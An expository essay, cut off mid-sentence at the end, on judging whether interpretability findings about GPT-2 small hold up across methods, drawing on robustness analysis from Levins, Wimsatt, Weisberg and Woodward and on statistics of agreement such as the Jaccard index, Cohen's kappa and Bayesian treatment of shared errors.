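# Robustness analysis and triangulation across interpretability methods

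## What interpretability findings are and how two of them are compared

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, and having all of them does not explain why the network gave one answer rather than another. Researchers therefore build tools for looking inside the network and use them to report findings. A finding might be that the network represents whether a text is in French, that a few of its components carry out a certain step, or that one word in the prompt decided the prediction.

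An interpretability result depends on both the network and the method used to study it. Robustness analysis, an idea from the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt, means checking whether a result holds across several ways of obtaining it that do not share the same errors. Triangulation is the closely related practice of using several independent methods on one phenomenon to find out whether it is an artefact of any one of them. Both require first settling what a finding consists of and what counts as agreement between two findings.

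### A small task in a small network

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, that is higher for tokens more likely to come next. It has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later components take as input. The network's activations are the values that pass through it on a given prompt.

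The most closely studied task in this model is indirect object identification, which comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. In the example, a difference of that size would make the odds of "Mary" over "John" about 35 to 1.

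By this measure GPT-2 small is very good at the task, ranking the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Yet it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for its own run. These figures need not conflict, since beating one particular wrong name is an easy test compared with others. But even a basic question like how well the model does the task can only be answered after choosing a scoring rule.

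Indirect object identification can be done by finding all the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. A circuit for this task in GPT-2 small would be the set of attention heads and connections that carries out something like these steps. Different methods have returned different candidate circuits.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". In the running example, a feature might be "this name has occurred before". Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in activation space, so that the further the activation extends in that direction,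 the more strongly the network represents the property.

Looking at single neurons rarely isolates such directions. A network can pack more features into its activations than the activations have dimensions (researchers call this superposition), and one neuron then responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual remedy. It is a small separate network, and researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are:

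z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

Here h is the activation of the network under study, a list of d numbers. The encoder turns h into a much longer list, z, and the function σ keeps every entry of z at zero or above. Each entry is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the original space. The decoder adds up these directions, weighted by z, to get the reconstruction ĥ. The first term of the loss penalizes bad reconstructions. The second, weighted by α, penalizes nonzero entries in z, and in the classic version L_reg(z) is the sum of those entries. Without this penalty the autoencoder could copy the activation across, because z has more entries than h. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

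Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup uses a dictionary of 16,384 latents, up to 64 of which can be active at a time, trained on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a label for it. Even a latent with a clear label is only a candidate feature, because the label may be wrong or the network may not use the latent's direction. Training starts from random weights set by a random number called the dictionary seed, so a different seed produces a different dictionary for the same network.

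### Circuits, ablation and patching

In circuit analysis, researchers represent the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one component to another when the first one's output feeds the second. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections said to produce a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) deliberately define a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They accept that this definition depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the recovery.

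The basic experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with something uninformative and measures how the output changes. Zero is a poor replacement because later components may rely on the activation's average value as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and instead used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, which preserve the sentence's grammar but remove the information about which name appears twice. However, an average can be a value that the activation never takes. For example, if an activation always lies somewhere on a circle, its average lies at the centre. Resampling avoids this problem by using the activation from one other real input.

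Activation patching is ablation with a carefully chosen second input. In the running example it could go like this:

1. Run the clean prompt, where the answer is "Mary", and store all activations.
2. Run a corrupt prompt that differs in one word: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer is now "John". Store these activations too.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but swap in one head's activation from the corrupt run.

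If patching a head's activation from the corrupt run into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5, the head carried information that mattered to the behaviour. This is called noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupt run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. Wang and colleagues found heads that took over a task only when other heads were disabled, and in such a case noising makes the head that normally does the task look unnecessary.

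Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the importance of an edge e as

S(e, x, x_corr) = E[Y(x, M_e(x_corr))] − E[Y(x, M_e(x))]

where x is the clean prompt, x_corr the corrupt one, M_e the activation that travels along the edge, and Y the chosen output measure. It is the result of the patched run minus the result of the clean run, −2 in the example above. This is a score for one pair of prompts. To get a circuit, the analyst averages the scores over a data set and then applies some rule for which edges to keep.

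Doing this exactly takes two runs of the network for every edge and every prompt. With 32,491 edges and only 100 prompts, that is about 6.5 million runs, so most researchers approximate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the slope of the output measure with respect to that activation. This treats the network as linear between the two prompts. EAP-IG refines the method by averaging the gradient at several points between them.

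Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces what the full network does. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, the analyst ablates everything outside it and compares the outputs with the full network's. Méloux and colleagues use two measures: the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole probability distribution over next tokens. Analysts differ on what counts as outside the circuit. Some ablate every edge the search did not select. Others keep all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge, which leaves much more of the network running and makes the circuit look more faithful.

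Faithfulness is also not enough to show that a circuit is the right one. Besides faithfulness, Wang and colleagues asked for completeness (the circuit contains all the nodes the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no irrelevant nodes).

### Attributions to the input

An attribution method scores each part of the input, or each internal connection, by its effect on the output. EAP scores connections, while the older and more familiar methods score inputs. For an image classifier, the input scores form a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. For the running example, each word of the prompt would get a score, presumably high for "Mary" and the second "John".

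*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes several standard attribution methods. Grad-CAM builds a heat map from gradients. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses around the prediction being explained. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to calculate each part's contribution by considering combinations of parts. All of these methods measure sensitivity, meaning which inputs the prediction depends on and how strongly. An attribution could correctly single out the second "John" without showing whether the network compares names, counts them or does something else.

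### What can change while the network stays fixed

If researchers retrain the network and find a different circuit, the new network may really work differently. When the network stays the same, any change in the finding has to come from the analysis. That leaves the analyst a good deal to vary:

- the method itself, for instance exact patching or a gradient approximation, a classic sparse autoencoder or a TopK one, LIME or SHAP
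- the ablation, along with the corrupt prompts that supply the replacement values
- the metric. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference over the plain probability, since probability can miss components that push against the right answer
- the threshold for keeping an edge, or the size of the dictionary
- the data sample: which prompts, from which templates, and how many
- the dictionary seed, for sparse autoencoders

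One complete set of such choices is a specification. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts seven of them for circuit discovery alone and took every option from a published implementation, so none of the variation comes from choices that nobody would make. (What Mahale calls the seed is the random number that selects the prompts. It has nothing to do with dictionaries.)

### Overlap between circuits

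Two specifications give two circuits, each a set of edges. The usual measure of their agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two circuits have 200 edges each and share 100. Together they cover 300 edges, so their Jaccard index is J = 100/300 = 0.33. This is lower than the 0.5 people tend to expect when two circuits have half their edges in common. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean J across resampled data sets is at least 0.8. For 200-edge circuits, that means sharing about 178 edges.

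An index of 0.33 is more than a hundred times the level expected by chance for two circuits of this size. Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Two circuits of 200 edges each, drawn at random, would share on average 200 × 200 / 32,491, or about 1.2 edges, out of nearly 399 in their union, which gives an index of about 0.003. Mahale's general formula for the chance level is k/(2|E| − k), for circuits of k edges in a graph of |E| edges.

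The chance level rises with the size of the circuits, and two random draws of 10,000 edges each already score 0.18. It also depends on how the graph is defined. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) gives GPT-2 only 2,041 edges. Counting the connections by hand gives the same total if the input of a whole attention layer is treated as a single destination. Mahale instead gives each of the 12 heads three separate inputs, which raises the number of edges entering attention layers from 870 to 31,320 and leaves the other 1,171 edges unchanged. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each component as a separate node at every token position and arrives at around 590,000 edges for this task.

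| Graph of GPT-2 small | Edges | Chance Jaccard index, two 200-edge circuits |
|---|---|---|
| One input per attention layer | 2,041 | 0.05 |
| Three inputs per head | 32,491 | 0.003 |
| Separate nodes for each token position | about 590,000 | 0.0002 |

An index of 0.05 can therefore be what chance would produce in one graph and clear overlap in another. Mahale warns that, at this scale, even overlap above chance is weak evidence. Two methods that both favour edges from late layers, or edges with large activations, would easily overlap more than random draws, even if neither were right.

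The Jaccard index is also low when one circuit is much larger than the other, even if they overlap fully. A 50-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 500-edge one scores 0.1. *The Validation Gap* (2025) therefore also reports the intersection over the minimum, which divides the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit and would give 1 here. Random circuits of these sizes would score about 0.015 on average (500/32,491). Both measures weight every edge equally, so circuits that share their most important edges but differ in minor ones can appear to disagree overall.

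### Matching latents between dictionaries

Two dictionaries can be compared by the directions of their latents. They have no edges to count, and their latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 5,012 in one has no connection with latent 5,012 in the other. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Gerasimov and colleagues count two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is 0.7 or more, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

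Comparing two dictionaries also requires a rule for pairing their latents. Best-match comparison pairs each latent in the first dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the second, so several latents may share a neighbour. One-to-one comparison uses each latent at most once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems, finds exactly. If the first dictionary has two near-copies of "this name has occurred before" and the second has one version, best-match comparison counts two matches and one-to-one comparison counts one. In practice the difference can be slight. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

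Chance agreement is calculated differently here because the analyst picks the closest match from many candidates. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. Two random directions in such a space have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, but the nearest of 16,384 random directions will on average have a cosine of about 0.14. A match at 0.7 would therefore be very unlikely by chance if directions were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, but real activations are not. If the relevant activity were confined to ten dimensions, about one random direction in a hundred would exceed 0.7, and a dictionary of 16,384 would almost always contain a match. The baseline for a real dictionary is therefore higher than the one calculated for evenly spread directions, and researchers have to measure it.

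### Rankings and verdicts

Attribution methods produce scores on different scales, so researchers usually compare how they rank the inputs. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings with ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. If one method ranks five words of the prompt as "Mary", the second "John", the first "John", "gave", "store", and another swaps the top two and the bottom two, four words each move one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.8.

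Two methods that ordered five words at random would reach a correlation of 0.8 or better one time in fifteen, because 8 of the 120 possible orders score that high against any given ranking. A score of 0.8 is therefore not decisive, even though the chance average is zero. With more inputs, high correlations are less likely to arise by chance, but the measure has another weakness. Most words in a long prompt barely affect the prediction, and the correlation gives their order as much weight as the order of the top words. For this reason, some comparisons use only the few highest-scoring inputs from each method, which means using the Jaccard index and its baseline again.

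All these measures compare what a finding looks like. Bayat Makou and colleagues insist on keeping that apart from what a circuit does, since two circuits could share few edges and still behave alike. To compare behaviour, one runs both circuits on the same prompts and notes where each gets the answer right. The raw rate of agreement is a treacherous number. If each circuit is right on 90% of prompts, and for unrelated reasons, they will still agree on 82% of them (81% where both are right, 1% where both are wrong). Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

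κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement of 82% in this case gives a kappa of 0; 91% would give 0.5.

Subtracting the agreement expected by chance can remove nearly all of the agreement between two circuits. Pairs of Mahale's circuits for indirect object identification agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but kappa was only 0.015. Larger circuits agreed on up to 92% of prompts because they were right more often, but kappa never rose above 0.047. The prompts one circuit got right therefore barely predicted which ones another would get right.

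## Robustness analysis from Levins to Wimsatt

A high Jaccard index shows that two analyses agree. Whether their agreement supports the finding depends on how easily they could have agreed on something false. Biologists and psychologists worked on this problem long before large neural networks existed.

### Independent lies

In the 1960s Richard Levins wanted to model populations that evolve while their numbers and surroundings change. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he estimated that a faithful model would take perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measured parameters. Biologists could not solve such a model, or make sense of the solution if they had one, so they had to simplify. They often could not tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplification.

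Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. If the models still lead to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem, because it probably depends little on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* traces the phrase to old advice for left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers, who were supposed to find the truth where independent lies overlapped.

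His main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, which means that they come to tolerate a wide range of conditions. The simplest of his three models has two environments, say wet and dry. Let W₁ and W₂ be an organism's fitness in each, and p the share of the environment that is wet. If wet and dry come in small patches and every individual meets both, the population grows at the rate

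pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂

If the whole population instead goes through wet years and dry years, growth multiplies from one generation to the next, and the rate is

W₁^p · W₂^(1−p)

In a made-up example, a specialist has a fitness of 2.3 in wet conditions and 0.1 in dry ones, while a generalist has 1.1 in both. In a patchy environment that is half wet and half dry, the specialist does better, with an average fitness of 1.2 against 1.1. But over one wet year and one dry year, the specialist population falls to 23% of its original size, while the generalist population grows by 21%.

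This model allows only two environments and gives every type a fitness curve of the same shape. Another of Levins's models drops both restrictions by letting environments vary continuously and letting the curve take any shape, as long as the area under it stays the same. Both models leave out genetics and only identify which population would do best. Levins saw that they shared this weakness, so he built one more model, with a single gene in two variants. Uncertainty favoured broader niches in that model too, provided the environment varied enough.

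He also gave an example of a theorem that is not robust, and it is the more instructive of the two for anyone comparing methods. The theorem is that a high intrinsic growth rate r leads to a smaller average population. One can derive it from the logistic equation, where x is the population and K the number the environment can support:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

The theorem also holds in a quite different model with many predator and prey species and no K. But Levins found that both results have the same explanation, so their agreement is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. In both models a high r speeds up population crashes as well as recoveries, which nobody had intended when defining r. The result can even reverse in the logistic model if one subtracts a term hx for losses to outside predators. The population then settles at K(1 − h/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and h = 0.1,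 it settles at 500 for r = 0.2 and 800 for r = 0.5.

Interpretability methods also rely on simplifications that are false in some cases. Edge attribution patching, for example, assumes linearity. On Levins's view, the methods could still support a finding together, as long as their simplifications are not false in the same way.

### Traits and methods

Psychologists had met a version of this problem in their tests. A person's score on a shyness questionnaire depends on how shy the person is and also on how that person fills in questionnaires. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and setting out all the correlations in one table. Here is a small one with invented numbers, for shyness and anger, each measured by a questionnaire and by classmates'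 ratings:

| | Shyness, questionnaire | Anger, questionnaire | Shyness, classmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, questionnaire | 0.50 | | |
| Shyness, classmates | 0.40 | 0.15 | |
| Anger, classmates | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait. Here the correlations across methods are respectable, at 0.40 for shyness and 0.35 for anger. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits correlate only weakly. Shyness and anger do correlate weakly when the methods differ (0.10 and 0.15), but when the method is the same they correlate at 0.50 and 0.45, which is higher than either trait's correlation with itself across methods. A child's questionnaire score for shyness predicts the same child's questionnaire score for anger better than it predicts classmates' ratings of the child's shyness, so the method contributes at least as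 much to these scores as the trait does.

An analyst who computed only the two convergent correlations would have missed this. The same can happen with attribution methods. Suppose LIME and SHAP both give their highest scores to "Mary" on the prompt about John and Mary. This is convergent evidence, but we can't learn anything about the network from it if both methods always give their highest scores to the second name, regardless of what the network does with that name. To check for this, the analyst has to include cases where the right explanations should differ.

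### Wimsatt's procedure

William Wimsatt brought these two lines of work together. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, argued that biologists' alternative models, psychologists' multiple tests and even the ordinary use of several senses all follow one procedure, which he named robustness analysis:

1. Analyse a variety of independent ways to derive, identify or measure something.
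2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Determine how far it stays the same, and on what conditions that depends.
4. Explain the relevant failures.

A report that two methods found the same attention head covers only the first half of this list. To cover the second half, it would also need to state on which prompts and with which ablations the methods find the head, and explain why they miss it elsewhere.

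Wimsatt thought that failures of agreement could be the most productive part of robustness analysis. If two instruments measure the same thing, that thing cannot have two incompatible properties, so any mismatch must come from how the instruments interact with it. Explaining the mismatch improves our knowledge of both the thing and the instruments. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small take over when others are disabled, which is a fact about the network that also explains why noising and denoising can disagree.

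Something real can also fail a robustness check. Wimsatt retells Campbell's example of the satellite pictures of Mars. Engineers combined many images to average out random noise and keep the constant features. The procedure also removed Mars's moon Deimos, because it was never in the same place twice. The engineers knew that Deimos was there and could adjust the program to recover it. An interpretability researcher who averages patching scores over thousands of prompts could easily miss a head that matters on only a few of them, and usually would have no independent reason to look for it.

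### Robustness as a criterion of the real

Wimsatt also treats robustness as our main reason for calling things real. We see the edge of a table where we feel it, and an illusion that fooled both senses in the same way would be very rare. He suggests that seventeenth-century philosophers relied on this when they placed shape and size in the objects themselves but colour and taste in the perceiver. Shape can be both seen and felt, but colour can only be seen.

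This criterion gives a fairly concrete meaning to the question of whether a feature is "really there" in a network. A direction that only one sparse autoencoder finds is like colour, which only sight detects. If an unrelated method also finds the direction, and changing the activation along it alters the output as expected, it is closer to shape, which both sight and touch detect. But people can apply the criterion wrongly, and Wimsatt calls all such procedures heuristics, meaning that they save effort but don't guarantee a correct answer, and that they fail in systematic ways.

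He supports the criterion with a calculation from reliability theory. If each step of an argument fails independently with probability p₀, an argument of m steps succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)^m. A ten-step argument with a 5% chance of error at each step succeeds only about 60% of the time. But if m independent arguments support one conclusion and each fails with probability p₀, they all fail with probability p₀^m. Three independent arguments that each fail 40% of the time all fail only 6.4% of the time.

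The calculation gives the chance that at least one argument works, which is what an engineer wants to know about backup systems. A researcher wants to know whether the shared conclusion is true, so probabilistic accounts of independence also include the probability that the arguments would agree if that conclusion were false. In both cases, most of the benefit disappears if the arguments or systems fail together.

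Wimsatt calls the result pseudo-robustness, and his case study is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. By the late 1970s biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, and nearly all implied that it would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade tested it in laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overpower opposing individual selection. Wade went back to twelve of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five.

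One of these assumptions was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how many new groups they produce, which leaves out the stronger source of selection. The modellers had not coordinated, and some were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt blames these assumptions on a common habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals. The models were not independent, even though different people built them. The warning also applies to interpretability, where separate teams often use the same ablation, prompt templates or gradient approximation.

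### Orzack and Sober's objection

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models proves very little. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, summarizes their argument as three cases that can arise when several models all imply a result R. If we know that one of the models is true, then R is true. If we know that all the models are false, their agreement does not make R true. If we do not know whether any of them is true, R remains unproven. Since Levins held that every model leaves things out and is to that extent false, his models seem to belong to the second case.

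Levins answered that this treats each model as a single claim, true or false, when a useful model is partly both. Let C be the core that all the models share, and V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on the parts that vary. If C and V₁ together imply R, C and V₂ together imply R, and so on, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R

If the Vs cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. If they cover only some, the conclusion is less certain, but confidence in it should grow with the range they cover.

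The logic is sound, but it supports only the claim that R follows from C and leaves open whether C is true. Levins accepts this. In his account, observation enters when the biologist chooses the core and the plausible variations, and again when testing the core's predictions. Orzack and Sober are therefore right that agreement cannot replace evidence for the core. The group selection models were wrong in the assumptions they shared, so adding another model with the same core would have made the false conclusion look better supported.

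Circuits allow a more direct test than Levins had. Suppose two methods return different circuits for indirect object identification, and both reproduce the behaviour. The edges they share are analogous to C, and the remaining edges to V₁ and V₂. An analyst can test whether the shared edges are enough to produce the behaviour by ablating everything else. If the behaviour disappears, each circuit was relying on edges of its own, and the shared edges alone are not a mechanism for the behaviour.

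### From agreement to a conditional claim

Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) turned Levins's strategy into a more explicit four-step procedure. The researcher first examines a group of models to see whether they share a result, then looks for the common structure that produces it. The researcher then interprets that structure as something in the world, and finally tests how much the models can change before the structure stops producing the result. The procedure yields a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present.

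Weisberg's example is the Volterra principle, according to which a pesticide that kills both a pest and its predators can leave more of the pest. In the basic model, with prey V and predators P,

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture and b the rate at which captured prey become new predators. Setting both equations to zero gives V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. A pesticide raises m and lowers r, so the balance shifts towards more prey and fewer predators. If one adds a limit on the growth of the prey, the formula for P changes, but the pesticide still moves both numbers in the same directions. The common structure is that the prey's equilibrium depends on the predators' death rate, while the predators' equilibrium depends on the prey's growth rate.

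Finding the common structure is the step most often missing when interpretability methods agree. Two methods may both assign a high score to one head, but the score does not explain why ablating that head changes the answer. To follow Weisberg's procedure, researchers would need to state something like "if this head copies the name that appears once, then disabling it will lower the logit difference on prompts of this kind", then look for prompts where this fails.

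### Four kinds of robustness

James Woodward, in *Some Varieties of Robustness* (2006), distinguishes four things that people call robustness, which differ in what varies. He warns that a reason for trusting one may not be a reason for trusting another.

Measurement robustness means that different procedures for measuring a quantity give the same value. The classic example is Jean Perrin's comparison of estimates of Avogadro's number from Brownian motion and several other phenomena. Inferential robustness means that a conclusion from a fixed body of data still holds when the assumptions used to analyse the data change. Derivational robustness, the kind Levins sought, means that the same result follows from models with different assumptions. Causal robustness is a property of the world, and means that a cause keeps producing its effect when the background conditions change.

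The usual checks on interpretability findings fall under different headings:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Replacing one method or ablation with another | Measurement robustness |
| Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new dictionary seed | Measurement robustness, with the same type of instrument |
| Changing the metric or threshold on the same recorded runs | Inferential robustness |
| Reproducing a behaviour from several simplified models of the network | Derivational robustness |
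| Repeating an intervention on other prompts, or with other heads disabled | Causal robustness |
| Running the method on a randomised network | Discriminant validity |
| Running the method on a network with a known mechanism | Accuracy |

A multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible specification, usually mixes several of these kinds of robustness. If the finding changes on new prompts, the analyst still has to work out whether the measurement was poor or the network behaves differently on those prompts. If the network does behave differently, the failure of causal robustness may be a correct finding about it.

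The distinction also limits Orzack and Sober's objection, which is about derivational robustness. Using another patching method produces new observations of the network, because the analyst intervenes and records what happens, whereas building another mathematical model of a population produces no new observations of the population. Agreement between patching methods can therefore be evidence in a way that agreement between models cannot. Agreement between interpretability methods is weaker evidence when they only process the same recorded activations in different ways, since any fault in the recording affects them all.

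### Criteria for explainable AI

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply these ideas to explainable AI (XAI), the field that produces attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. They start from the difficulty that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare a method's output with. They call an explanation robust if several methods with the same goal agree on it, and they add a condition like discriminant validity. Let z be an input together with the network's output for it, and let X(z) and X̂(z) be the explanations that two methods give. Some transformation φ makes the two comparable, for instance by turning SHAP's scores into a heat map. With d as the distance between explanations and d′ as the distance between input–output pairs, explanatory robustness (ER) requires:

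ER-1: d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < t₁

ER-2: if d′(z₁, z₂) > t₂, then d(X(z₁), φ(X̂(z₂))) > t₃

The thresholds t depend on the context. Under ER-1, the methods should agree about the same case, and under ER-2, their explanations should differ when the cases do. Two quite different cases may occasionally deserve the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version of ER-2, in which such cases only have to be unlikely to get the same explanation.

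Before comparing methods, they want each one to pass a test by itself, which they call explanation method robustness (EMR):

EMR-1: if d′(z₁, z₂) < t₄, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < t₅

EMR-2: if d′(z₁, z₂) > t₆, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > t₇

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones. Both pairs of criteria also have a global version, which compares explanations of whole networks instead of single predictions. A method fails the global form of EMR-2 if it produces the same picture for a trained and an untrained network, as many saliency maps have done.

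They put EMR first because agreement on a particular prediction could be a fluke, or all the methods could be wrong in the same way. An analyst with no correct answer to check against can still test whether each method behaves sensibly across cases. A method that highlights the same part of every image will pass EMR-1 perfectly and may agree with another method that does the same, but it fails EMR-2. Schuster and Boge cite a published case of this kind, in which very similar saliency maps accompanied two radically different predictions. They also cite the opposite fault, in which adding a constant to the input changed several kinds of saliency map although the network's prediction stayed the same.

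The order matters less if the analyst has already tested agreement across many cases. Suppose two methods satisfy ER-1 on every case and ER-2 on every pair of distant cases. By the triangle inequality, X(z₁) and X(z₂) are then more than t₃ − t₁ apart, so the first method satisfies a form of EMR-2 whenever t₃ is larger than t₁. EMR-1 does not follow, because two methods could agree on every case and still both give erratic explanations for nearly identical cases.

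EMR-1 is also the more debatable requirement. It assumes that a network treats similar cases similarly, but a network might reach the same answer to two nearly identical prompts through different computations. An accurate method would then fail the test. The result depends heavily on how the analyst defines d′, which Schuster and Boge leave open.

Passing both tests does not make an explanation correct, and Schuster and Boge do not claim that it does. Methods that pass EMR can still contradict one another, in which case Schuster and Boge would trust none of the explanations. Their evidence consists of studies in which a method's failure to meet a criterion showed that it was untrustworthy. They propose using benchmarks with known correct explanations to measure how often explanations that meet all the criteria are right.

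## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence the more their errors overlap, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose an analyst suspects that a certain attention head in GPT-2 small copies the name that appears once, and gives this mechanism a probability of 0.5 before running any test. Suppose also that a method gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is real and 0.3 if it is not. (These rates are invented.) After one positive result, Bayes' theorem gives the mechanism a probability of

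(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Now a second method with the same two rates also gives a positive result. To update again, the analyst needs to know how often both methods are positive when the mechanism is real, and how often both are positive when it is not. The separate rates of the two methods do not settle this:

| Errors of the two methods | Both positive, mechanism real | Both positive, mechanism not real | Probability after two positives |
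|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Partly shared | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Fully shared | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The second method is equally accurate in all three rows. The first positive result raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1. A second positive result triples the odds again if it is independent of the first and multiplies them by about 1.4 if it is partly dependent. If it is fully dependent, as in the bottom row, it leaves the odds unchanged, which is the extreme case of what Wimsatt calls pseudo-robustness.

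Adding more methods of the same kind does not solve the problem. If a false mechanism has a 0.20 chance of producing positive results across a whole family of methods at once, then no number of positive results from that family can raise the probability that the mechanism is real above 1/(1 + 0.20), or 0.83. By contrast, ten methods with independent errors would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

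"Independent" here means independent given whether the mechanism is real. Good methods will still agree more often than chance, because they respond to the same facts. In the top row, both methods give a positive result 45% of the time, while two unrelated methods with the same rate of positives would both do so 36% of the time. A correlation between two methods' results therefore does not show that they share errors. To test for shared errors, researchers need cases where they already know whether the mechanism is real.

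### Choosing a second method

Harris (2025) notes in *Robustness Reexamined* that until recently Bayesian accounts of robustness relied on this kind of probabilistic independence. One difficulty is that researchers seldom know the joint error rates. Agreement can also be stronger evidence when the methods' errors are dependent than when they are independent. If each method correctly gives a negative result whenever the other gives a false positive, their errors are strongly dependent, but they never give a false positive together, so a positive result from both is conclusive.

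In *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (2016), Kuorikoski and Marchionni treat triangulation as a kind of experimental control. The researcher changes the procedure to find out whether a peculiarity of the original one produced the result. The two procedures can have a lot in common, as long as they do not share the likely source of error.

Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives a rule for choosing the new method. Researchers have detected a result in one or more ways, and their favoured hypothesis, H, would explain this. Usually some rival hypothesis, H′, would explain it too. A new method helps if H predicts that the method will give the same result and H′ predicts that it will not.

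Harris takes the example of Brownian motion from Schupbach. In 1827 Robert Brown saw pollen granules jiggling in water. Einstein later explained the motion by collisions with molecules, but a sexual drive in the pollen could also have explained it. Seeing the same motion in inorganic particles rules out this rival explanation. The second observation would still be valuable if it shared the microscope, the water and the observer with the first, because the rival explanation doesn't depend on any of them.

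Schupbach measures how well H explains some evidence E by

ε(E, H) = (Pr(H|E) − Pr(H|¬E)) / (Pr(H|E) + Pr(H|¬E))

which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when H makes E much less surprising. The invented method above would score (0.75 − 0.125)/(0.75 + 0.125), or about 0.71. Let E now stand for all the detections so far and R for a positive result from the new method. Schupbach proves that R raises the probability of H under these conditions:

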